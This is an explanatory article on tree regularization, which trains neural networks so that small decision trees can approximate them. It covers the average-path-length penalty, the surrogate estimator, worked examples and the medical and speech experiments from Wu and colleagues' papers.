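# Tree regularization: training neural networks that a small decision tree can approximate

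## What is tree regularization, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Tree regularization trains a neural network so that a small decision tree, which is a short flowchart of yes-or-no tests, can reproduce most of the network's predictions. It adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the size of the tree needed to copy the network. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, mainly with medicine in mind. Neural networks often predict better than simpler models, but nobody can tell by looking at a network why it gave a particular patient a high risk, and many clinicians are reluctant to rely on a prediction they cannot check.

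Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have steered those patients away from the treatment that had kept them alive. The model's accuracy did not reveal the problem, but a person who could follow the calculation from measurements to prediction might have caught it.

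### Networks, losses and penalties

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of measurements, called features, such as a patient's blood pressure and breathing rate. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The results become the inputs of the next layer of units. For a yes-or-no question, the final output is a probability, such as the probability that the patient will need a ventilator.

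Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the known outcomes. With the logistic loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, a prediction of 0.9 for an event that happened gives a loss of about 0.1, while a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. In gradient descent, the training program adds up the losses over the examples, computes which direction to change each weight to lower the total, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats.

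A large network can reach a very low loss by fitting accidents of its training data, and its predictions then fail on new cases. To counter this, practitioners often add a second term, a regularizer, so that training minimizes

total loss + λ × penalty(weights)

The regularization strength λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error. The penalty has no effect when λ = 0 and far outweighs the prediction error when λ is very large. The two usual penalties are L2, the sum of the squared weights, and L1, the sum of their absolute values. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* explains that the L2 penalty shrinks the weights toward zero by multiplying them by a factor slightly below one at every step. The L1 penalty tends to make many weights exactly zero.

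Tree regularization keeps this formula but replaces the penalty with the average path length (APL), the mean number of tests an input passes through in a decision tree fitted to the network's predictions. This tree is called the distilled tree, and the network being trained is called the target network.

Wu and his co-authors mostly measure how well a model predicts by its AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The share of correct answers can mislead. If one patient in twenty dies, a model that predicts survival for everybody is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

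### What a person can work through

A decision tree makes a prediction through a sequence of tests, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. The outcome of each test determines the next one, until the path reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2021) gives a very small example, distilled from a network trained on an artificial task with 14 on-off features. If the first feature is off, the tree predicts "no", which covers 2,546 of 5,000 inputs. If the fourth feature is off, it predicts "no" for 1,744 more. The remaining 710 get a "yes" only if the fifth feature is off. The whole tree therefore amounts to predicting "yes" when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off, and "no" otherwise.

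Each test uses a single feature, so the splits are axis-aligned. On a plot of two features, the border between "yes" and "no" consists of horizontal and vertical pieces. A tree can easily express a rule such as "over 65 and short of oxygen", but it has to approximate the slanted border of a rule such as "yes if the two features add up to more than 1" with a staircase, and each extra step requires another test. A network can express the second rule with two weights and a constant. So a network can have few weights, or small ones, and still need a large tree to approximate it. Wu and colleagues say that L1 and L2 penalties sometimes make a network easier to interpret but are not guaranteed to.

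The three-test tree is attractive because it is simulatable. In Lipton's strict sense, this means a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". A person can work through three tests in seconds, but a network with one layer of 36 units, applied to the 35 vital signs and lab results in the sepsis data of *Beyond Sparsity*, needs nearly 1,300 multiplications for a single prediction. Few of the intermediate sums would mean anything to a doctor. With the tree, a clinician can change one measurement and see whether the prediction changes. They can also check each test against medical knowledge, and would easily notice one that lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma.

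Many trees lack this property, and other kinds of model can have it. Lipton points out that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work needed to make one prediction, since the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path through it. He considers a "reasonable" amount of time subjective, though the limits of human thinking keep it within several orders of magnitude.

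*Beyond Sparsity* largely assumes that small trees are easy for people to follow. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) tested a similar assumption in a user study. Its evidence favoured decision trees over both neural networks and logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Participants consistently failed to work through the largest networks, which suggests that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. But the study included no other models that required as many operations, so the number of steps, more than the type of model, may explain the failure.

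### Fitting a tree to a finished network

Researchers were using trees to explain networks long before tree regularization. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) fitted a tree to an already trained network without changing the network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle. It submits inputs to the network, records the outputs, and grows a tree to reproduce them.

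When a tree is grown from ordinary data, each split divides the examples, so later tests are chosen using fewer of them. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests above a given point and having the network label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 instances to choose each split. At each step, the algorithm expands the node that it estimates will most increase fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and network give the same answer.

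Craven and Shavlik tried this on four data sets. One of their baselines was C4.5, a standard algorithm that grows a decision tree from the true labels.

| Data set | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Accuracy of the C4.5 tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
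| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were between 1.4 and 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every data set, though the difference was not statistically significant on the promoter data. They were also small. On the protein-coding data, the TREPAN tree had 10 internal nodes and the C4.5 tree had 155. However, a TREPAN test can combine several conditions ("at least two of these three hold"), so the node count somewhat understates the tree's complexity.

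These networks were small, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units, yet the promoter tree disagreed with its network on one case in seven. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes because, in some domains, only a very large tree describes a network with high fidelity. The cap keeps the tree readable, but the tree's predictions may then differ from the network's.

TREPAN doesn't require a network to be built or trained in a particular way, but ordinary training minimizes only prediction error, so it doesn't favor networks that a small tree can approximate. Two networks that predict equally well have the same loss, even if three tests can trace one network's border and the other's is full of bends. For this reason, Wu and colleagues call distillation after training a "somewhat ill-posed problem" in the journal paper. Fitting a tree to an already trained network often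 produces a tree that is too large to follow or one that oversimplifies.

### The case for acting during training

The alternative is to take the tree into account when choosing the network. Deep networks have many weight settings with about equal accuracy, but some of these compute the same function. For example, renumbering the units in a layer changes the list of weights but not the function, so the distilled tree stays the same too. A penalty on tree size therefore helps only if some settings compute different functions and still predict about equally well.

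Such settings are probably common. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes the Rashomon effect, the tendency for one task to have many quite different models of equal quality, and notes that these models may give different predictions for the same individual. Because prediction error does not distinguish these models, we can use a second criterion to choose among them with little or no loss of accuracy.

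*Beyond Sparsity* suggests that, given the many optima, "one might hope to find more interpretable models" that predict equally well. But having many optima doesn't guarantee that one is interpretable, because every equally accurate network might require a huge tree to approximate it.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a condition under which some good models must be simple: every complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ of it. If we pack as many balls of radius δ as possible into the set of good models, with their centres at least 2δ apart, each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls, and a larger set has room for more balls. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) makes the same argument and attributes the abundance of good models to noise. If that is right,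 hospital outcomes are a promising place to look for simple models that perform well, because they depend on many things that charts don't record.

Tree regularization, though, depends on the starting assumption that a small tree can approximate some accurate network. A tree of unlimited size can come close to almost any network. Whether a tree of ten tests can do so depends on the data, and the argument about balls offers no way to know in advance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the journal paper that they had implicitly assumed a network both accurate and simulatable exists. In many domains, they say, it may not, because any strong penalty greatly increases error. Experiments have to test this assumption one data set at a time, by raising λ and checking whether the distilled tree shrinks before the AUC falls.

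On the artificial task with 14 features, the distilled tree did shrink, from nine tests at λ = 1 to the three-test tree described above at λ = 1,000. At λ = 1, some inputs went through eight tests. However, the researchers had generated the labels from a simple rule, so a small, accurate tree existed.

Training may not find a suitable network even where one exists. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, report that repeated runs from different random starting weights often ended at different minima, which made the original method unreliable. The method relies on there being many optima, so that the penalty can favor a simpler one, but this also makes the result vary between runs.

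### Three papers

*Beyond Sparsity* appeared in 2018 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. Some earlier methods had built interpretability into training, for example by having a network highlight the words that led to its prediction about a text. Wu and colleagues object that a list of important features does not let anyone reproduce the prediction. They say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to train deep models specifically to have decision boundaries that people can easily simulate. Most of their experiments use time-series data from patients with sepsis, patients with HIV, and recorded speech.

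The regional paper followed at AAAI in 2020. It addresses the concern that one small tree cannot work for all inputs by using a separate small tree for each of several regions fixed beforehand, such as surgical and non-surgical patients. The original single-tree version has since been called global tree regularization. The 2021 paper, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, presents the global and regional versions together and adds experiments on small images of handwritten digits and clothing.

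## How is a network's closeness to a small tree measured?

To compute the average path length (APL) at a given point in training, Wu and colleagues build a distilled tree from the network at that point. The APL depends on both the network and how they build the tree.

### Building the tree

The calculation starts from a reference dataset, a fixed collection of inputs from the training data. The network predicts a probability for each input, and a cut-off, usually 0.5, turns it into a "yes" or a "no". These answers, not the true outcomes, become the tree's labels, so a tree that copies the network perfectly also copies its mistakes.

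In time-series data, every time step counts as a separate input. For example, one of the sepsis trees in the journal paper covers 100,852 hours of patient data. The networks in these experiments are recurrent and carry information forward from earlier hours, but the tree uses only the current hour's measurements.

An algorithm called CART then grows the tree. It starts with all the inputs in one group, tries every feature and threshold, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. It measures mixing by the Gini impurity, which for yes-or-no labels is

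2p(1 − p)

where p is the share of "yes" answers in the group. The impurity is 0 when all the answers are the same and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when they are evenly split. CART then does the same within each new group. It stops when a group is pure, or when any further split would create a group smaller than the minimum leaf size, h.

Because CART picks each test for its immediate benefit and never revises earlier choices, it can miss the smallest tree. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two on-off features is on. A tree with three tests can reproduce this. But if all four combinations are equally common, neither feature reduces the impurity on its own, so CART may start with an irrelevant feature. APL therefore measures the tree that CART finds, even though a tree with a shorter average path may exist.

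The last step is pruning, which removes parts of the tree that contribute nothing. In the appendix to *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu and colleagues prune from the leaves up to the root, removing a node whenever this lowers the squared error on validation data. The journal paper uses a slightly different rule for the regional version, removing any subtree that doesn't affect performance on held-out data.

The two rules differ in how they treat a test whose branches both lead to the same answer. Such a test lengthens the path without changing any prediction, and a tree could contain any number of them, so one network could have many different APLs. The second rule removes these tests, while the first can leave them in place because removing them doesn't improve anything. Wu and colleagues also fix the random seed of the tree-fitting program so that the same weights always produce the same tree.

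### The formula and the training objective

If θ stands for the network's weights and the reference dataset holds N inputs, then

APL(θ) = (1/N) × Σ PathLength(tree, xₙ)

where the sum runs over the reference inputs xₙ, and PathLength is the number of tests between the root of the tree and the leaf that xₙ reaches. The leaf itself doesn't count. A network that predicts several outcomes needs a tree for each, and the penalty adds up their APLs. The sepsis network has five outcomes, so a total of 50 would mean an average of ten tests per tree.

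Training looks for the weights that minimize

Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ × APL(θ)

Here yₙ is the true outcome and ŷₙ is the network's predicted probability. The first term compares the network's predictions with the true outcomes, and the second depends only on the predictions. Training replaces APL(θ) with the output of the path-length estimator, a small second network, because gradient descent cannot use the tree directly.

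### A worked example

The calculation is easy to follow in the artificial task with 14 on-off features. Wu and colleagues generated 100 sequences of 50 time steps, or 5,000 inputs, using two hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves randomly between a few unobserved states, and its current state determines the probabilities of the visible features. The "signal" model has five states and produces the first seven features. The "noise" model produces the other seven, which are unrelated to the label. The label is "yes" only when the signal model is in its first state and the first feature is on.

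They trained recurrent networks on this task at different values of λ. The counts printed in the distilled trees show how many inputs get their answer after each number of tests:

| Tests before the answer | Inputs at λ = 1 | Inputs at λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,546 | 2,546 |
| 2 | 449 | 1,744 |
| 3 | 587 | 710 |
| 4 | 161 | 0 |
| 5 | 153 | 0 |
| 6 | 334 | 0 |
| 8 | 770 | 0 |

At λ = 1,000, the APL is therefore

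(2,546 × 1 + 1,744 × 2 + 710 × 3) / 5,000 = 8,164 / 5,000 = 1.63

At λ = 1, the same calculation gives 14,778 / 5,000 = 2.96. Three of the nine tests in that tree use noise features, so the lightly penalized network had fitted chance patterns in the data. The three-test tree at λ = 1,000 uses no noise features.

With λ = 1,000, going from the larger tree to the smaller one lowers the APL by 1.32 and the penalty by about 1,323. The simpler network has a lower total of loss and penalty as long as its summed loss is less than 1,323 higher, an average of about 0.26 for each of the 5,000 predictions.

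According to the printed counts, every leaf in both trees is pure, so each tree agrees with its network on all 5,000 inputs. The figure contains an error, because it gives an impurity of 0.256 for the root of the three-test tree, while the counts there (587 "yes" answers out of 5,000) give 0.207. The APLs above rely on the counts.

The three-test tree only approximates the true rule, although Wu and colleagues say that it "recovers the true generative process". The rule depends on a hidden state, which the tree can only estimate from the fourth and fifth features. In the first state, the fourth feature is on half the time and the fifth is never on. The tree predicts "yes" only when the first and fourth features are on and the fifth is off, so it misses half of the true "yes" cases. In the second state, the fourth and fifth features are each on half the time, so that state looks like the first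 a quarter of the time.

The published probabilities of moving between states imply that the signal model spends about 29% of its time in the first state and 18% in each of the others. At those frequencies, about 23% of the tree's "yes" answers should be wrong. No yes-or-no rule that looks at a single time step would make fewer mistakes overall, because different states often produce the same features. A recurrent network could do better by using earlier steps. But if the tree matches all of this network's answers, the network's yes-or-no answers didn't use those earlier steps.

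The appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* lists path lengths as high as 37 for the same task, which are hard to reconcile with this example. Testing an on-off feature twice on the same path is pointless, so a path through a CART tree on 14 such features can have at most 14 tests. The listed values therefore can't be average path lengths over those 14 features, and they shouldn't be compared with 1.63.

### Why path length and not the number of nodes?

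Wu and colleagues chose path length over the total number of nodes, a more obvious measure of a tree's size, because they define simulatability by the work needed to make a prediction. A path's length is the number of yes-or-no questions a person has to answer. They also argue that a node count might penalize an accurate tree that handles most cases quickly but needs more involved logic for a few outliers.

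From the larger tree above to the smaller one, the number of tests falls by two-thirds, from nine to three, but the APL falls by less than half. About half the inputs reach a leaf after the first test in both trees, so the tests further down lengthen the paths of only the remaining inputs.

In Lipton's terms, average path length (APL) captures the work needed for one prediction but not the size of the model. It therefore suits a doctor who wants to follow the prediction for one patient better than an auditor who wants to check the whole tree against medical knowledge. Wu and colleagues suggest that a tree with an APL of up to 10 may still be simulatable. If every path in a tree has ten tests, the doctor would answer ten questions, but the auditor would have to read every test in the tree, and there can be up to 1,023 of them.

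Wu and colleagues also compared the two measures on four public datasets from the UC Irvine repository, each with between 4,898 and 48,842 rows. The datasets cover responses to a bank's marketing, telescope readings of gamma rays, adults' incomes and the quality of Portuguese wines. They penalized the APL in one set of networks and the total number of nodes in another, using an estimator to predict the node count from the weights. They scored the networks by F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds, and is 0 if the model finds none.

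The node-count penalty did worse. As λ rose, the networks also jumped from complex and accurate to simple and inaccurate, with few of medium complexity. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. A limit on nodes constrains the tree more tightly than a limit on path length, so it tends to produce trivial trees. The node count also varies more from one set of weights to another, which makes it harder for the estimator to learn.

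The second explanation is about the estimator, so we can't tell from the experiment whether node count is a worse goal or only harder to train for. The plots also compare all the networks by APL, which the node-count networks weren't trained to reduce. Another problem is that node counts are larger than APLs. The nine-test tree above has 19 nodes, including leaves, but an APL of 2.96. If the same 20 values of λ were used for both penalties, the node-count penalty was several times stronger at each value, which would leave fewer settings in the useful range.

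The single-tree form of the APL penalty had a similar problem. On these datasets, Wu and colleagues saw the F1 score drop quickly towards 0 as λ rose, much as it did with the L2 penalty. The results favor path length, but they are weak evidence that node count couldn't work.

### What a low APL can hide

The lowest possible APL is 0, which a network reaches by giving every input the same output, because the tree is then a single leaf with no tests. On the artificial task, a network that always predicted "no" would be right about 85% of the time and have an APL penalty of 0. Only the prediction loss discourages this solution, so training will lead to it if λ is too large.

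Wu and colleagues found such a case in a hybrid model, in which a recurrent network corrects the predictions of a hidden Markov model and the penalty applies only to the network. At λ = 7,000 the APL was 0.000 and the hybrid's AUC matched that of the hidden Markov model alone to five decimal places, so the penalty had in effect stopped the network from correcting the predictions.

A network can also have an APL of 0 without being trivial, because the tree copies only its yes-or-no predictions. Suppose no patient has more than a 40% chance of developing a complication. A well-trained network would give every patient a probability below 0.5, so it would always predict "no". It might still use a very complicated calculation to separate patients with a 5% risk from those with a 35% risk. Its AUC could be high, since AUC depends only on how the network ranks patients, but its APL would be 0 however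 it ranked them.

APL also depends on the reference dataset, even when the network's weights stay the same. The network from the worked example has an APL of 1.63 on the full dataset. If the dataset includes only the 2,454 inputs whose first feature is on, the tree doesn't need to test that feature. Then 1,744 inputs need one test and 710 need two, which gives an APL of 1.29. On the other 2,546 inputs, the network always answers "no", so no tests are needed and the APL is 0.

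Since APL is an average over these inputs, complicated rules for a small group add little to it. If 99% of patients need one test and the other 1% need 20, the APL is only 1.19. Wu and colleagues wanted this tolerance for outliers, but a low APL therefore doesn't guarantee a short path for every patient. It also doesn't cover patients unlike those in the reference dataset, because the APL algorithm, unlike TREPAN, generates no new inputs.

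The minimum leaf size has a less visible effect. Wu and colleagues found it important to tune this setting, and the appendix to *Beyond Sparsity* lists 25 for the artificial task, 1,000 for the sepsis and HIV data, and 5,000 for speech. The journal paper gives 1,000 for all the real-world tasks, but its printed tree for HIV patients' adherence to treatment has a leaf with only 57 cases, so at least that tree must have used a different setting.

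A large minimum leaf size keeps the tree short by preventing CART from making fine distinctions, even where the network makes them. In the journal paper's tree for deaths in hospital among sepsis patients, one leaf holds exactly 1,000 hours of patient data. The network gave one answer for 486 of these hours and the opposite answer for 514, but the tree has to give the same answer for all of them because another split would have produced a leaf with fewer than 1,000 hours.

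Overall, that tree disagrees with the network on 2,413 of the 100,852 hours used to fit it, or 2.4%. All of the disagreements fall in five of its 14 leaves, which contain 6,926 hours, and in those leaves the tree disagrees with the network 35% of the time. The overall figure would therefore be of little use to a doctor whose patient ended up in one of the five.

None of these disagreements add to the penalty, because the training objective has terms for prediction error and path length but not for fidelity. Two networks whose trees have the same APL get the same penalty, even if one tree matches its network on 98% of inputs and the other on 85%. In principle, training could lower the APL by moving a network's complexity into regions of the input too small for the tree to capture. Suppose a network answers "no" everywhere except in 400 of the 100,852 hours. With a minimum leaf size of 1,000,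 every leaf has a majority of "no" answers. If pruning then removes the tests that change no answer, the APL is 0, the same as for a network that always answers "no".

Wu and colleagues address this in a single sentence, saying that they always keep the tree's "accuracy parameter" fixed, so that the tree is "forced to model the network well". This is convincing when the minimum leaf size is 1, because CART then keeps splitting until every leaf is pure before pruning, and any complexity in the network's answers shows up as longer paths. The only exceptions are inputs with identical features to which the network gives different answers, as a recurrent network can because it remembers earlier steps. Wu and colleagues used a minimum leaf size of 1 to measure APL in the image experiments.

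Keeping the minimum leaf size fixed achieves less when it is set to 1,000. Every network in an experiment still goes through the same tree-fitting procedure, so looser settings can't explain a lower APL at a higher λ. But the algorithm in the journal paper takes only the network, the reference dataset and the minimum leaf size as inputs, and it doesn't require any minimum level of agreement between the tree and the network.

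## How can gradient descent minimize a penalty that has no gradient?

A slight change in a network's weights usually leaves the average path length (APL) unchanged, so the APL gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The path-length estimator, which Wu and colleagues call a surrogate, predicts the APL from the target network's weights. Training then uses the gradient of this prediction.

### Why the APL has no useful slope

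A classifier with one feature and one adjustable number is enough to show the problem. Suppose it gives a patient with measurement x a probability of "yes" equal to 1 / (1 + e^(t − x)), which passes 0.5 when x equals the threshold t. Five patients have measurements of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the true outcome is "yes" for the last three. With a minimum leaf size of 1, moving the threshold has these effects:

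| Threshold t | Patients who get a "yes" | Prediction loss | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 1.44 | 1 |
| 4.9 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 4.41 | 0 |

When the threshold moves from 2.5 to 2.6, every probability changes a little, and so does the loss. But the same three patients get a "yes", so the distilled tree still needs one test. The APL stays at 1 until the threshold passes 5, when every answer becomes "no" and the APL drops to 0. The APL's slope is zero on both sides of this jump and undefined at the jump. Raising λ doesn't help, because it only multiplies a slope that is already zero.

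Larger networks have the same problem. For one outcome, a network can give at most 2^N different sets of yes-or-no answers to N reference inputs, so the APL can take only a limited number of values and must jump between them. Some jumps may be large, because changing a single answer can make CART choose a different first test and build a different tree below it.

Some optimization methods don't need gradients, and Wu and colleagues tried two kinds for the journal paper. One kind estimates a gradient by slightly changing a calculation's inputs and observing how the result changes. The other, direct search, includes the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which keeps a set of candidate solutions and repeatedly replaces the worst. The researchers found that these methods either took an unreasonable amount of computation or tended to stop at poor solutions that depended on the starting point, which made the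 results hard to reproduce.

The paper gives no figures for the computation required, but the number of weights suggests it would be large. The largest sepsis network has 41,400 weights. Perturbing them one at a time would mean fitting 41,400 new trees for a single training step, and most of those trees would have the same APL as before. Nelder–Mead keeps one more candidate than there are weights, so it would need 41,401 complete networks before it could start.

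### The path-length estimator

The estimator takes all of the target network's weights as its input and outputs one number, the predicted APL. In *Beyond Sparsity* it has a single hidden layer of 25 units. Each of its training examples is a whole network: a list of weights θⱼ, paired with the true APL that CART gives for those weights. With J examples, the estimator's training minimizes

Σ (APL(θⱼ) − estimate(θⱼ))² + ε × (sum of the estimator's squared weights)

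The first term is the squared prediction error over the J examples. The second is an ordinary L2 penalty with a small strength ε.

The estimator is a smooth function, unlike the tree, so the training program can calculate how the estimate changes with each of the target network's weights. It then multiplies these slopes by λ and adds them to the slopes of the prediction loss.

The examples come mostly from the training run itself. Each time gradient descent updates the target network, it produces a new list of weights, and the program can compute the APL for that list. This leaves few examples early in training. Later on, the older ones describe a network that has since changed a great deal. Wu and colleagues used four measures against these problems in 2018:

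- They sampled weight lists at random and computed the true APL of each.
- They trained extra copies of the target network without the penalty, from different random starting weights, and added those weights to the examples.
- They kept only the examples from a fixed window of recent epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
- They retrained the estimator at regular intervals.

The estimator typically learned from 50 labelled weight lists for the artificial tasks and 100 for the medical and speech data. Each retraining went through these lists 1,000 times on the artificial time series and 5,000 times on the real data. A bigger estimator with 100 hidden units did worse because it overfitted. It predicted the APL extremely well for a few iterations, then its accuracy quickly fell.

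### The training loop

Put together, the 2018 method works like this:

1. Train several copies of the target network without the penalty, each from different starting weights, and save their weights. Add some randomly sampled weight lists.
2. Compute the true APL for each saved list.
3. Train the estimator to predict these APLs from the weights.
4. Take a small batch of training examples and compute the target network's prediction loss. Feed the network's current weights to the estimator, and add λ times the estimated APL to the loss.
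5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to the target network's weights, keeping the estimator's own weights fixed, and move the target network's weights one small step.
6. Save the new weights and compute their true APL.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the next retraining is due. Then discard the examples that have fallen out of the window, add new sampled ones, and train the estimator again.
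8. At the end of training, fit the final distilled tree to the finished network.

CART supplies the estimator's labels and the final tree, but no gradient passes through it. If the estimator mispredicts which changes would shorten the tree, step 5 moves the weights in the wrong direction, and nothing corrects the estimator until the next retraining.

### The repairs of 2020

Two years later, Wu and colleagues reported in the regional paper that the estimator's accuracy had been very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. The problem got worse when they needed a separate estimator for each region, so they made three changes that they say would also improve the single-tree method.

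The most important change is that the program now makes the extra examples by mixing recent weight lists. If the window holds J lists, the program draws J random shares that add up to 1, with every combination of shares equally likely, and uses them as weights to average the lists. It makes between 100 and 1,000 such mixtures and computes the true APL of each. According to the journal paper, the earlier random restarts and randomly sampled weights had "introduced more noise than signal".

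The second change is to fix the random seed, which makes tree fitting deterministic. Without a fixed seed, the same weights could have different APLs, but an estimator can predict only one value for each input. Wu and colleagues also suggest averaging the APL over a fixed set of seeds, in case a single seed favors certain features.

The regional paper gives the squared error of the estimated APL over five runs of 500 epochs:

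| Version | Mean squared error | Maximum squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Without mixtures | 0.069 | 0.987 |
| With mixtures | 0.015 | 0.298 |
| Random tree fitting | 0.116 | 1.731 |
| Deterministic tree fitting | 0.024 | 0.371 |

The mixtures reduce the typical error from about 0.26 to 0.12 tests on a path, and deterministic fitting reduces it from 0.34 to 0.15. The two comparisons start from different errors, so their gains can't simply be added.

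The third change prunes tests that don't change any answer. Wu and colleagues say that this "dramatically improves the stability of results", but they don't report its effect on error separately. They show its effect together with that of the fixed seed, on an artificial task with 25 regions. The network learned strange and ineffective borders without these two changes. When the mixtures were left out, the penalty had almost no effect on the borders.

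### What it costs in time

On the speech data, an epoch took 3,977 seconds with tree regularization and 2,116 seconds with an L2 penalty. The 3,977 seconds include retraining the estimator, which Wu and colleagues did only once every 25 epochs. If the other 24 epochs each take as long as an L2 epoch, the average is about 2,190 seconds, or about 3.5% longer than with L2.

On the sepsis data, an epoch with retraining took 2,015 seconds, about 2.5 times the 822 seconds for the same network without tree regularization, although *Beyond Sparsity* describes the runtime as less than twice that of L2. Averaged over 25 epochs, the increase is again small, at about 6%. These tests used recurrent networks with only 10 units, which have 1,130 weights for speech and 1,440 for sepsis. The networks behind the main results had 23,100 and 41,400 weights.

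The regional paper gives newer timings for a feedforward network on intensive-care data. An epoch took 2.39 seconds with L2 regularization. For the global tree, Wu and colleagues list 5.90 seconds to make 1,000 mixtures and compute the APLs, and another 21.42 seconds to train the estimator. The journal paper repeats the numbers but assigns them differently, with 5.90 seconds as the base time for an epoch and 21.42 seconds for making the mixtures, computing the APLs and training the estimator. Either way, retraining the estimator takes several times as long as an ordinary epoch, so the overall time depends mainly on how often it is retrained.

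The papers are inconsistent about how often the estimator was retrained. For the medical and speech experiments, *Beyond Sparsity* reports retraining every 25 epochs, and only that interval is consistent with the average of 2,191 seconds. The journal paper gives every 25 steps for the same experiments, but every epoch in its discussion of limitations. On the sepsis data, with 7,070 training patients in batches of 256, an epoch has 28 steps. Retraining every 25 steps would therefore mean about once an epoch, and would make each epoch about 2.5 times as long. Retraining every 25 epochs adds little time, but the same estimator then has to guide 700 consecutive steps.

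### Can 100 examples determine the gradient?

Each of the estimator's 25 hidden units has one input weight for every weight in the target network. The sepsis network has 41,400 weights, so its estimator has 1,035,000 input weights. These are trained on about 100 recent weight lists from the target network, plus any extra examples added during training.

Each weight list is a point in a space with 41,400 dimensions, and the differences between 100 points cover at most 99 independent directions. The points don't differ at all in the remaining 41,301 directions, so they contain no information about whether the APL would rise or fall there. The estimator still has a slope in those directions, but it comes largely from the estimator's random initial weights.

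The errors in the table above measure how well the estimator predicts the APL, but gradient descent uses the estimator's slope. An estimator could be almost exactly right about every network along the path training has taken and still be wrong about networks to either side of that path, so these errors don't show whether its slope is accurate.

Mixing recent lists of weights doesn't add any directions, since an average of the lists lies within the same 99 dimensions as the lists themselves. With 100 lists and all combinations of mixing proportions equally likely, the mixtures also spread only about a tenth as far from the center as the original lists do. The current network is the newest of the 100, so it will usually be near the edge, while nearly all the mixtures are near the middle. The mixtures clearly improve the predictions, but probably by making the estimator more stable around recent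 weights rather than by adding information about which direction to move next.

The randomly sampled weights and restarts used in 2018 added directions in weight space, but they describe networks far from the current one, which may be why they were mostly noise. These networks' weights can also look unrelated even when their trees are alike, because reordering a network's units rearranges its weights without changing its tree.

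The estimator can plausibly work anyway, because it doesn't need to be accurate in every direction. Recent weight lists differ mainly in the directions the prediction loss has been pushing the network. If the APL rose during those updates because the network was starting to fit chance patterns, the examples include that rise, and the penalty can counteract it. A step in a bad direction also becomes an example at the next retraining.

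The results suggest that the slope carries at least some information. In *Beyond Sparsity*, the sum of the sepsis network's APLs for its five outcomes falls from 94.2 without the penalty to 48.2 at λ = 2,000 and 13.4 at λ = 8,000. But pushing the weights hard in almost any direction can also shorten the tree, by ruining the network's predictions. At λ = 8,000 the AUCs are between 0.50 and 0.53, little better than guessing, so shorter trees are evidence for the estimator only when the network still predicts well.

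Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the journal paper that tree regularization lacks theoretical guarantees like those of L1 and L2. The L2 penalty's slope with respect to each weight is exactly twice that weight, so it doesn't have to be estimated. They accept that if the target network's weights change suddenly, the estimator may fail and training may take some poor steps. But they say the estimator "will adapt and correct itself following retraining", and that the mixtures will give it many variations of the unusual weights.

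Retraining helps more than the mixtures do, provided it happens often. In a window of 100 lists, a single unusual list makes up 1% of each mixture on average, and more than 5% of only about six mixtures in 1,000. But retraining can't undo the steps already taken, and the errors made in the meantime don't necessarily cancel out, because gradient descent moves the weights towards any place where the estimate is low, including places where it is wrongly low.

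### Larger networks

With 25 hidden units, the estimator has fewer units than the target network but about 25 times as many weights, although Wu and colleagues expect it to be much smaller. Using it still takes little computation. One estimate for the sepsis network takes about a million multiplications, while running the network on a batch of 256 patients, with an average of 15 hours of data each, takes about 160 million. Labelling the examples and retraining the estimator take much more computation than using it.

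*Beyond Sparsity* says that the extra examples let the method scale to recurrent networks with hundreds of units, though the largest network in its results tables has 100. The journal paper's image experiments used a larger network, with about 149,000 weights judging by the layer sizes. Its estimator takes those weights as input to a first layer of 128 units, so that layer has about 19 million weights. Wu and colleagues added batch normalization and weight decay, two common stabilizing techniques, to this larger estimator and retrained it every epoch.

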